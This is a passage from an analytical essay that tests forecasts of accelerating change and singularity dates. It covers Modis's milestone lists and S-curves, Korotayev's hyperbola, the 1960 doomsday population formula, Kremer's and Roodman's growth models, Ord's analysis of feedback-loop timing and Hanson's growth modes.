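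Modis's canonical list has almost the same spacing as the imaginary one. In the dates given in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis 2012), each milestone from the Big Bang to the Internet is on average about 2.2 times as old as the next. For 26 of the 27 intervals, the gap is between 35% and 75% of the earlier milestone's age. Some of this regularity may come from how he built the list. He sorted the 302 dates into time buckets that get wider on a logarithmic scale going back, and sized them so that each contained one cluster. He says the clusters were already visible on ordinary graphs, but wide buckets for the distant past merge events that narrow ones would have kept separate.

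Some of the original lists show no acceleration towards the present. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year, in which a second stands for nearly 500 years. His last eleven entries, from the first dynasties to modern science, are 400 or 500 years apart, so the gaps show no acceleration for about 5,000 years. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be filling one second after another. The museum's list has a gap of 1,700 years between writing and the pyramids, then one of about 4,100 years between the pyramids and Columbus, where it ends. Of the 12 lists that Modis took from other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century. The steepest part of the canonical curve therefore rests mostly on Modis's own choices, which weakens Kurzweil's claim that many independent sources agree.

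Modis has raised the objection against his own data. When a woman told him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. He conceded that fading memory "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern".

That makes the line poor evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't show that there was none, because a log-log plot would look similar if invention really had sped up. Recency bias also varies with what authors admire. When the Italian scholar Polydore Vergil published a catalogue of inventions in 1499, he credited most of them to ancient peoples, though he included printing. Paige and Perreault measured a rise in the number of steps toolmakers needed to make a stone tool, which doesn't depend on anyone's list of great events.

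The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a related criticism in *The Singularity Is Always Near*. The explosive part of an exponential curve seems to be just ahead wherever one stands, because the curve has the same shape everywhere. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil agreed that the singularity is not a discrete event. His forecast therefore depends less on the exact point where a line converges. The milestone plots also provide less support for the date of 2045, which he bases mainly on trends in computing and brain research.

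### Modis's S-curve

Modis thinks the same milestones show that change is about to slow down. He began by defining the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all the milestones on his list were equally important, which gives

complexity added = constant ÷ years until the next milestone

The measure assumes that all milestones are equally important, so a milestone with a 50-year gap after it adds ten times as much complexity as one with a 500-year gap. Because complexity is calculated from these gaps, any bias in the list also biases the measure. The results also depend heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If the Internet mattered less than the invention of writing, the short gap after it would not mean that it added more complexity.

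Modis fitted an exponential curve and a bell-shaped curve to the results, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. The bell-shaped curve, which describes the growth rate of an S-curve, rises almost exponentially at first, peaks at the midpoint and then falls. In 2002 it fitted somewhat better, with a statistical confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential, and it peaked around 1990.

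That difference is too small to settle the matter, especially since Modis warned that the percentages left out some sources of error. When he applied the method to another author's list of 13 events, the peak moved to about 1860. He called the agreement exceptionally good, given how coarse that list was, but a 130-year disagreement is too large for forecasting this century. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* allows that the milestones could be either the first half of an S-curve or the run-up to a singularity.

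The two curves did at least make different predictions:

| Modis's paper | Next milestones on the bell curve | Next milestones on the exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2038, 2083, 2152 | about 2013, 2020 and 2023, with all the rest before 2026 |
| 2012 | 2033, 2078 | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 |
| 2026 | about 2050, after AI in 2023 | none given |

The exponential curve predicted poorly. It implied an endless series of milestones before 2026, each as important as the Internet and arriving at ever shorter intervals. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis pointed out that three milestones should have arrived by 2018, but he had seen none.

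Modis's own curve also gave the wrong date for the next milestone. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) adds AI as a new milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than he forecast in 2012 and 15 years earlier than he forecast in 2002. The paper uses a shorter list of milestones that starts with fire, and it puts the peak of complexity at about the present. According to its forecast, the next cluster of milestones, perhaps in bioengineering, nanotechnology and quantum computing, is due around 2050 and should add less complexity than AI.

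This forecast depends on very few numbers. The last four milestones on the new list date from 1903, 1949, 1995 and 2023, so the gaps between them are 46, 46 and 28 years. The two gaps before those were 287 and 103 years. Most of the evidence that the acceleration is fading therefore comes from the second 46-year gap, which was no shorter than the one before it, and the next gap did shrink. Moving the Internet's date or splitting twentieth-century physics into two milestones could change the result.

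The older dates have also changed between lists. The 2012 list dates *Homo sapiens* to 555,000 years ago and the domestication of fire to 325,000 years ago. The 2026 list puts fire first, at 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000 years ago. Revisions of this size barely move the points on a logarithmic scale, which is one reason such plots look more certain than the archaeology behind them.

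Modis holds that no natural growth stays exponential, and that a series of small S-curves always forms part of a larger one that also levels off. Kurzweil accepts that there must be a limit, but argues that technology won't come near the physical limits on computation this century, so growth will level off too late to prevent a singularity. Milestone dates can't settle this disagreement, because the early part of an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential curve. Modis calculates that the exponential is 15% above the S-curve only when the S-curve has reached about 13% of its ceiling.

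It is also hard to tell a ceiling from a pause. In the same 2012 chapter, Modis announced the end of the "Internet rush", writing that use in the United States had already reached its ceiling at 72% of the population and that the European Union would not rise much above 67%. More than 90% of Americans now use the Internet. Modis did allow for a new S-curve to begin after a decade or so of slow growth, but a ceiling that can later rise does little to constrain forecasts.

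Modis's S-curves for world population show how much a forecast depends on the period of data used. A curve fitted to the figures since 1950 levels off at around 9 billion people, while one fitted to the figures since the time of Christ reaches a ceiling of 1.75 trillion around the year 2700. He put the uncertainty on the larger ceiling at up to 75% either way, but even the bottom of that range is almost 50 times the smaller estimate.

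### Dates in the late 2020s

Two Russian researchers took the opposite route from Modis and looked for the point where the gaps shrink to nothing. The physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of turning points from the origin of life to the information revolution, independently of Kurzweil. His first estimate of the point of convergence, published in 2005, was about 2004. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change, later reanalysed both lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and Its Big History Implications* (2018). He used a simple hyperbola:

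events per year = C ÷ (T − t)

Here *t* is the date, *T* is the date of the singularity and *C* is a constant. As *t* approaches *T*, the rate of events rises toward infinity. The best-fitting *T* was about 2029 for the milestones Kurzweil had used and about 2027 for Panov's. Korotayev thought it significant that a well-known formula for world population growth also reaches infinity at about that time.

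Korotayev's method improves on Kurzweil's plots by estimating the date of convergence from the data. Kurzweil measured everything in years before the present, so his line could only converge on the present. But if older events are more likely to be forgotten and left off a list, Korotayev's curve will still converge near the time the list was written. Both lists date from the early 2000s. The last two milestones in Modis's version are about 45 years apart, so a convergence date 25 years after he compiled it is about as close to the time of compilation as such a list can produce.

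The historical pattern fits this explanation well. In 1909, Adams expected the limit in 1921. Panov's date was 2004, within a year of his paper. Modis's exponential curve, drawn from the year 2000, ended before 2026. Each author placed the culmination of history within a few decades of his lifetime, as the historian in 1500 would have done. Adams used phases instead of a list, so his case is only loosely comparable.

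The hyperbola's prediction is difficult to refute even over short periods, because there is no rule for deciding what counts as a milestone. If the hyperbola converges in 2029 and milestones keep approaching that date at the average rate in Modis's list, the next three after the Internet should fall in about 2014, 2022 and 2026. The spread of deep learning could count as the first and ChatGPT as the second, but both could also belong to a single milestone, AI, which is how Modis counts them.

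Korotayev expects global development to slow down gradually after 2029, rather than technology to explode that year. His view is therefore closer to Modis's than to Kurzweil's. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) also finds that cosmic evolution was slowing down for the first few billion years after the Big Bang. Kurzweil's single law of acceleration would then cover only part of the history he applied it to.

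### Measuring invention without choosing events

A better test would apply the same rule to every year, without relying on anyone's judgment of which events were great. Patents are the obvious candidate. The physicist Jonathan Huebner argued in 2005 that the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* dismissed his claim as no more credible than Kurzweil's. The 1873 date came from dividing the number of entries in a printed history of science and technology by world population, so it still depended on a compiler's choices. The 1916 date came from US patents per person.

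US patents per person have passed their 1916 peak. The patent office granted about 44,000 patents in 1916, 62,000 in 1980 and 354,000 in 2019, or roughly 43, 27 and 108 per 100,000 Americans. About half of the recent patents went to applicants abroad, but the rate for American inventors alone has also passed its old peak. The rise since 1980 may not reflect faster invention, because during those years courts widened what inventors could patent and companies began to collect patents as bargaining chips. A simple count also gives minor improvements the same weight as major inventions such as the transistor.

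*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), by the economists Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou and colleagues, estimates the importance of patents from their wording. It compares the text of millions of US patents since 1840 with the patents that came before and after. A patent scores highly if it is unlike earlier ones but similar to later ones, which suggests that it introduced something other inventors then took up. The paper counts the top tenth as breakthroughs.

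In a computer analysis of patents, breakthroughs came in three waves. Electricity and transport led the first in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity led the second in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications led the third after 1980. The lulls between them are hard to reconcile with a pace that doubles every decade. The method misses inventions that nobody patented and cannot be used on recent ones until later patents exist. But it applies the same test to a patent from 1880 as to one from 1990, so the pattern is not caused by people remembering some periods better than others.

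Estimates of *productivity*, the output that people get from a given amount of work and other inputs, cover a longer period. *When Did Growth Begin?*, by Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson, uses wages, population and other records to estimate productivity in England from 1250 to 1870. It finds no growth before about 1600, slow growth for the next two centuries and faster growth after about 1810. This is good evidence that technological progress sped up, at least in England, and it doesn't depend on a list of inventions.

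The acceleration did not continue smoothly after that. In the United States, output per hour grew by about 1.8% a year between 1870 and 1920, 2.8% between 1920 and 1970, and 1.6% between 1970 and 2014, according to Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). Growth was fastest in the middle period, even though far more people were doing research by the end. Productivity also reflects education, investment and how quickly businesses adopt inventions, so it is a delayed and indirect measure of invention.

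Computing is Kurzweil's best evidence of acceleration. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought, using 49 machines built over the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The growth rate therefore rose, on a measure that other people can check. But he picked computing because it was improving so fast, and other technologies have behaved differently. Airliners became much faster between the 1920s and the 1960s, but today's fly at about the same speed as the early jets.

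## Growth that speeds up with size

Population figures avoid the problem of choosing milestones, and for most of history they are also a rough guide to technology. Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence. When farmers found better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep, the extra food mostly supported more people and did little to make anyone richer. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) uses estimates from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who put average income at $467 a year in 1 CE and $566 in 1500, in 1990 dollars. Income therefore rose by about a fifth in fifteen centuries, while the population grew from 170 million to 425 million.

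Estimates of early GWP rest on the same reasoning. The series in Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people each producing $400, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, for a total of $1.6 billion. Early GWP is therefore little more than a population estimate converted to dollars, so neither series is independent evidence for the other. They diverge after 1800, when income per person began to climb. Roodman prefers GWP because he thinks output is a better guide than population to how much a society can innovate.

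### The doomsday formula

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, fitted a formula to about two dozen estimates of world population since the time of Christ. Many animal populations grow more slowly as they get crowded, because the animals compete for food. The three engineers suggested that people are different because they can communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against hunger and other dangers, so it may grow faster. Their formula was

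population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)<sup>0.99</sup>

The part in brackets is the number of years left until late 2026. Since the exponent is almost 1, population roughly doubles each time that number halves. In 1800 there were 227 years left, so population should have doubled by about 1913. It rose from 900 million in 1800 to 1.8 billion in 1920.

When no years are left, the formula divides by zero and population becomes infinite. The fitted date, 2026.87, corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, and the engineers put "Doomsday" and the full date in their title. The title was evidently a joke, since their margin of error was five and a half years either way. This is the population formula that Korotayev compared with his milestones.

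| Date | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 billion |

For more than thirty years, world population kept up with the joke forecast. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 article in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and population was still ahead in 1994, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* It then fell behind quickly. DeLong (1998) put it at 6 billion, when the formula gave 6.4 billion.

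The break was visible earlier in the growth rate. Under the formula, the annual percentage rate is about 99 divided by the years left, which gives 1.5% in 1960, 2% in 1977 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half. It dropped below the formula's rate in the 1970s, but population was by then so far above the curve that it stayed above it for about another two decades. Anyone who checks a hyperbola only against the *size* of a population or an economy may therefore notice very late that the pattern has broken.

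The formula also fails when extended into the past, where it gives a population of one person roughly 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. It fitted two thousand years of estimates to within about 7% on average, but that is no reason to trust it outside those years.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that larger populations grow faster. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived this from an explicit economic model. He started with a simple equation for output, in which *A* is the level of technology and *p* is population:

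output = *A* × *p*<sup>α</sup>

The exponent α is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed. Doubling the number of farmers on the same fields less than doubles the harvest. Dividing by *p* gives income per person:

income per person = *A* ÷ *p*<sup>1−α</sup>

Kremer then added the assumption of Thomas Malthus that population rises when income is above some basic level and falls when it is below. Better technology raises income for a while, people have more surviving children, and income sinks back to where it was. For income to stay constant, *p*<sup>1−α</sup> must grow as fast as *A*, which means that

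growth rate of population = growth rate of technology ÷ (1 − α)

If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

His other assumption concerns where technology comes from. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An idea costs the same to discover whether ten people use it or ten million, and one person's use of it leaves just as much for everybody else. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas, and all of them benefit from every idea. If *g* is the average person's contribution, technology grows at the rate *g* × *p*. Substituting this into the last equation gives

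growth rate of population = [*g* ÷ (1 − α)] × *p*

The growth rate is proportional to population, which makes growth hyperbolic. Suppose 100 million people improve technology by 0.02% a year, so that population grows by 0.06%. Once there are 200 million people, technology improves by 0.04% a year and population grows by 0.12%.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990. He divided the record into 37 periods and compared the growth rate in each with the population at its start. Each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model implies. The line accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The table applies his slope to several dates, including one long after 1990.

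| Year | Population | Growth predicted by Kremer's line | Actual growth in the period that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 170 million | 0.09% a year | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | 4.3% | under 1% (current rate) |

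The result did not depend on the oldest figures. The slope was almost the same when Kremer used only the period after 200 BCE, and it was between 0.50 and 0.82 in three other scholars' population series. The relationship is much looser over a few centuries, though. In Kremer's table, population grew by about 0.12% a year between 1000 BCE and 1 CE, but by only 0.04% a year over the next thousand years, even though there were more people to have ideas. He attributes such lapses to disasters, including the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, whose effects average out over very long periods. That's reasonable for a theory of history, but a forecast for this century covers too short a period for much averaging.

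In the fuller version of Kremer's model, population can't keep up once technology improves fast enough, so people get richer and eventually have fewer children, which keeps population from becoming infinite. Kremer also allowed for new ideas becoming harder to find. Even if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the population growth rate still rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, so growth can accelerate even while each researcher achieves less.

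### Regions cut off from one another

World history is a single case, so Kremer looked for regions that had developed separately. Rising seas at the end of the ice age cut most of the contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If these regions all began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have progressed faster.

In 1500, larger regions had more advanced technology, as the model predicts. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania, which had lost some of its tools. On tiny Flinders Island, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. Kremer calculated that if size made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

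He also used the model to calculate population densities, choosing *g* so that the figure for the Old World came out right.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts almost no growth in Australia and Tasmania, but its figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimate. It also requires ideas to affect growth about six times as strongly as they did in the world regression. Kremer suggests that the population figure for 10,000 BCE may be too low, and that it was wrong to treat Africa south of the Sahara as fully connected to Eurasia.

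The ranking is the better evidence, but there are only four or five regions, and they differ in more than size. A large landmass has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate as well as more people, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more inventors from the effect of more species to domesticate.

### Roodman's formula and its finite date

Roodman applied the same idea to GWP. Without its random element, his model is

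growth rate = *s* × *y*<sup>*B*</sup>

where *y* is GWP, *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to size. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate, as in Kremer's model of population. Roodman's preferred estimate, from GWP since 10,000 BCE, is about 0.55. Doubling the economy then raises the growth rate by 46%, for example from 3% to 4.4%.

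The formula reaches infinity at a date that anyone can work out from *B* and the current growth rate. Call the growth rate *r*. When *y* grows at the rate *r*, *y*<sup>*B*</sup> grows at the rate *B* × *r*, and so does the growth rate itself. This means that 1/*r* falls by exactly *B* every year. The growth rate becomes infinite when 1/*r* reaches zero, so

years until infinity = 1 ÷ (*B* × *r*)

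At 3% growth, 1/*r* is 33.3. It falls by 0.55 a year and reaches zero after about 61 years. Most of the acceleration comes near the end:

| Years from now | Growth rate at that moment | Size of the economy (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 |
| 30 | 6% | 3.5 |
| 45 | 12% | 12 |
| 55 | 32% | 76 |
| 61 | infinite | infinite |

The wait is sensitive to *B*. At 3% growth, it would be 33 years if *B* were 1. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses DeLong's GWP figures, gives about 200 years for an economy growing at 1%, which corresponds to a *B* of 0.5.

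Roodman's fitted model gives a median date of 2047 for reaching infinity, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The median is well before 2080, which is 61 years after his data end in 2019. To reach infinity in 28 years, the formula needs a starting growth rate of 1 ÷ (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%. Even the latest date in the range, 2063, requires just over 4%, but the world economy grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

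The gap arises because the model calculates growth from the size of the economy, not from its recent growth rate. In the long record, larger economies grew faster, and the economy of 2019 was larger than any before it, so the model gives it a growth rate higher than its actual one. The discrepancy widens every year. On a smooth path to 2047, GWP in 2026 would be about 69% larger than in 2019 and growing at nearly 9% a year, whereas seven years of growth at 3% would make it 23% larger. A forecaster who accepts Roodman's *B* but starts from the world's actual growth rate should therefore put the date decades later than 2047.

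Other choices of data also move the date, though by less. Roodman uses one figure per decade after 1950 because short-term ups and downs in yearly figures may hide the long-run trend. With yearly figures, *B* falls to 0.43. Adding three estimates from before 10,000 BCE moves the median to 2041, or to 2060 with yearly figures. Roodman also tested for a consistent error in the ancient figures by reducing the earliest values to about a third and later ones by progressively less. This moved the date only to 2050. The test does not address doubts about the shape of the early record.

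AI Impacts tried a harsher test by asking what dates people would have predicted in the past, all of which have now gone by. Extrapolating growth from about 1 to 500 CE reaches infinity between 1700 and 2000, and extrapolating growth from 1300 to 1950 reaches it in the late twentieth century.

### Adding chance to history

A smooth curve has no room for plagues, wars or lucky inventions, so Roodman added a random term. In simplified form, his full model is

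growth rate = *s* × *y*<sup>*B*</sup> + δ + random shock

Here δ is a constant that allows for steady losses, such as skills that people forget. The shocks arrive continuously, and each one affects the economy's later path. For example, a plague that shrinks the economy also lowers its later growth rate, because that rate depends on the economy's size. Roodman borrowed the mathematics from finance, where economists use it to model prices that follow a trend but also fluctuate randomly.

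Roodman could then simulate alternative histories. In 20 that started in 10,000 BCE, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while others still had not by 5000 CE. He imagines that in the early case somebody invented the wheel a thousand years sooner and other breakthroughs followed. He then ran 10,000 paths from the same starting point, and actual GWP mostly stayed between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This match gives the model only limited support, because he had fitted it to that same history.

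In Roodman's model, a path starting from the GWP of 2019 has only about a 1 in 10<sup>69</sup> chance of *never* exploding. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible but avoidable. The figure assumes that the model is correct, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the real probability. Such figures can also shift a lot. The version fitted to a million years of data gives a 98% chance, from its starting point, that the economy never takes off, which would make civilisation a fluke. Roodman suspects that the model is too simple to cover both the time before language and the time after it.

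In a more severe test, he fitted the model at each of 14 dates using only earlier data, simulated the next period and found the true value's percentile among the simulated paths. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern from one date to the next.

Gross world product (GWP) in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths the model projected from 1700. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the projections for those years already accounted for the earlier high values. In a series of 14 observations, three such results in a row would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The industrial revolution was therefore more abrupt than the model allows, which supports the rival view that growth comes in separate stages. All four values since 1990 were low relative to the projections, as recent growth has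 been slower and steadier. These recent misses matter more for a forecast, because the next acceleration would have to start from current conditions.

### What a predicted infinity means

Nobody in this debate expects infinite output, but the prediction is hard to dismiss as careless curve-fitting, because Roodman gets similar behaviour from standard economic models once technology depends on investment. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. The first generation invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, which raises each input from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36. Growth has sped up even though people invest the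 same share of output.

Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate. Robert Solow did so in the 1950s, which is why his model settles into steady growth. Roodman objects that richer societies spend more on research, so technology should depend on output. His own model has a similar weakness. It depends on more output leading to more of every input, including people, and falling birth rates have broken the link between output and population.

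Roodman thinks that a model that reaches infinity stops being accurate somewhere before that point, because something it leaves out has become important. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who interpret such a point as a sign of an abrupt "change of regime", like water turning to steam. On that interpretation, a forecaster can expect a break in the trend but can't tell its direction from the model.

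The model leaves out natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of resources that sunlight slowly renews and production depletes, the simulated economy took off as before, used up its resources and collapsed. He doesn't offer this as a forecast, partly because the people in the simulation never change their behaviour as resources run down. But the simulation shows that a model can match the acceleration so far and still end in a crash.

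The equations also leave out delay. They treat innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread around the world instantly, but real inventions take time to make and adopt. Suppose the growth rate in Roodman's formula responded to the size of the economy only once every 25 years, roughly a human generation. Starting from 3%, growth would rise to about 4.5% after 25 years, 8.5% after 50 and 27% after 75. The economy would be about 16 times its present size in year 61, when the continuous formula reaches infinity, and more than 40,000 times its present size by year 100. Delays can remove the infinity, but some other limit is needed to keep the projections believable.

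Roodman concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could surge or plunge. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of the next surge if the long-run pattern continues. His evidence supports this much weaker claim better than it supports a date of 2047.

### The time around the feedback loop

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) works out exactly when delay rules out a *finite-time singularity*, meaning growth that reaches infinity by a definite date. He focuses on AI systems that help to build better AI systems, but his mathematics applies to any process in which each improvement speeds up the next.

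Suppose a quantity *A* grows continuously, with a yearly increase that depends on its size. If the increase is *A* raised to any power above 1, even 1.001, there is a singularity, meaning that *A* reaches infinity by a fixed date. The power in Roodman's formula is 1.55. If the increase is instead *A* multiplied by its own logarithm, growth is still faster than exponential, but the percentage growth rate rises too slowly for *A* ever to reach infinity. Economists tend to miss this possibility because they nearly always use powers.

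Only a narrow range of formulas behaves this way when growth is continuous, but the range is much wider when improvements arrive in steps. Ord calls the time taken by one pass through the feedback loop the *generation time*. For AI, this might be the time one system needs to design and train its successor. If every pass takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can fit into any finite period. Each pass adds a finite amount, so the total is also finite, however fast the amounts grow.

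A singularity therefore requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the improvements to add up to an unlimited one. Ord illustrates the requirement on time with a scenario that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster machines, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, after which the AIs have completed infinitely many doublings. If generation times instead shrink more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter of the first, and so on, they still approach zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

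Whether *A* reaches infinity in finite time depends mostly on how fast the loop times shrink, rather than on the size of each improvement. If they shrink fast enough, adding the same small amount in every loop is sufficient, but otherwise even squaring *A* in every loop is not. A falling doubling time doesn't show that the loops are getting shorter, because doubling times also fall when the loop length stays the same and each improvement is proportionally bigger than the last.

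Ord's result applies to the historical hyperbolas because the loop in Kremer's model runs through people, who have to be born and grow up before they can invent anything. A loop with that delay can produce faster-than-exponential growth for thousands of years, but it cannot produce a singularity. AI Impacts similarly argues that population could not double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility. The hyperbola fitted the past because human generations were short compared with the centuries over which growth was changing, and it must fail once the predicted doublings take less time than raising a child.

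AI could shorten the loop by doing the work of human researchers, but Ord doubts that the loop could keep getting shorter indefinitely. Some improvements to AI, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds, but they would soon run out unless other parts of the system improved too. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. He thinks it plausible that growth would speed up while the loop shortened, settle at a fast exponential rate once the loop could shorten no further, and finally level off.

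A singularity would be hard to recognise in advance from growth figures. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Growth is accelerating, but if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure never reaches infinity. Similarly, the growth rate of GWP has risen enormously since 10,000 BCE, but that alone does not show that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

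## Growth in separate stages

Output rose more abruptly during the industrial revolution than Roodman's model allows. The world economy may instead go through a series of *growth modes*, growing at a roughly constant rate for thousands of years and then switching to a much faster one. Historians have often divided the past into hunting, farming and industry, but usually without equations. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) turned these three periods into a formula and used it to estimate when a fourth might begin and how fast the economy would then grow.

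### Hanson's three modes

Hanson revised the paper several times and the figures changed as he did so. The fits described here come from the version of May 2000. He took DeLong's estimates of GWP and replaced the three oldest with two newer population figures, about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and about half a million around 750,000 BCE. That left him with 54 data points, and he looked for the combination of exponential curves that came closest to them. His preferred fit uses three:

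| Mode | Doubling time | Annual growth | Became the largest mode | Doublings of GWP it added | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BCE | 8.9 | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 2020 | 9.2 by 2000 | about 140 times |

Hanson measured the speed-up for hunting against the growth of animal brains, which he treated as an earlier mode. The largest brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years after animals became common in the fossil record.

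The table gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the world economy has never doubled that fast. It took about 15 years when Hanson was writing. The discrepancy comes from how he joined the modes together.

### Sharp and gradual transitions

Hanson first tried adding the curves up, as if each mode were a separate sector growing at its own pace. The faster sector starts tiny, overtakes the slower one and then dominates the total. This worked well only with four curves. He needed a mode between farming, which doubled every 860 years in this fit, and industry, which doubled every 15. This mode doubled every 58 years and was the largest from 1730 to 1903. He labelled it "??" because it matched no obvious stage of history. It seemed necessary only because the switch from farming to industry was slower than a simple sum allows.

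He therefore replaced the sum with a formula that economists call *constant elasticity of substitution*:

GWP = (old<sup>*a*</sup> + new<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>1/*a*</sup>

If *a* is 1, GWP is the ordinary sum of the two modes. If *a* is very large, GWP equals the larger mode, so the switch is instant. As *a* approaches zero, the switch takes longer. The growth rate at any moment is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and *a* controls how quickly the weight moves from the old mode to the new one.

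Relative to their doubling times, farming arrived sharply and industry gradually. The best-fitting *a* for the switch to farming was 2.4, so farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or between two and three of its doubling times. For industry, *a* was only 0.094. The same shift takes about 430 years, which is shorter but spans about 67 of industry's doubling times.

Hanson read the two values as evidence of how the modes affected each other. Farming and hunting compete for the same land and workers, so one tends to displace the other. Farming and industry help each other, because better farming frees workers for factories, which supply farms with better tools.

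Because the transition is very gradual, industry does not become the larger mode until 2020. Hal Finney told Hanson that when he read the March 2000 version, which gave the date as 2019, he first took it for a typo. Taken literally, the date would mean that most of the twentieth-century economy, including its factories and offices, still belonged to the "farming" mode. Hanson acknowledged that this counts against reading the labels literally.

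It also means growth should keep rising even if no fourth mode appears. With his figures, growth would be nearly 6% a year in 2026 and about 8% in 2100, approaching 11.6% after that. Over this century, the preferred version of the stage model therefore looks much like continuous acceleration.

### A next mode that doubles in weeks

Hanson estimated how fast a fourth mode would be by assuming that it would speed growth up by about as much as earlier modes had. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, the economy would grow more than six-million-fold in a year. He admitted that it is hard to see how this could happen. But he pointed out that even a "slow" mode with a doubling time of two years would last only 40 years if it went through 20 doublings, which is more doublings than any earlier mode went through.

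For the date, he assumed that each mode multiplies output by a similar amount before the next takes over. He didn't combine the past cases into an average. Each one gave a separate "sample date":

| Fit | What stays similar from mode to mode | Sample dates |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of four curves | total growth of GWP | 1963, 2032, 2066, 2162 |
| Preferred fit | total growth of GWP | 1976, 1996, 2072 |
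| Preferred fit | the new mode's own doublings after it becomes the largest | 2067, 2075, 2120 |

The last date in each row is based on brain growth, which went through about 16 doublings. The dates in the third row are later than those in the second mainly because the count begins in 2020.

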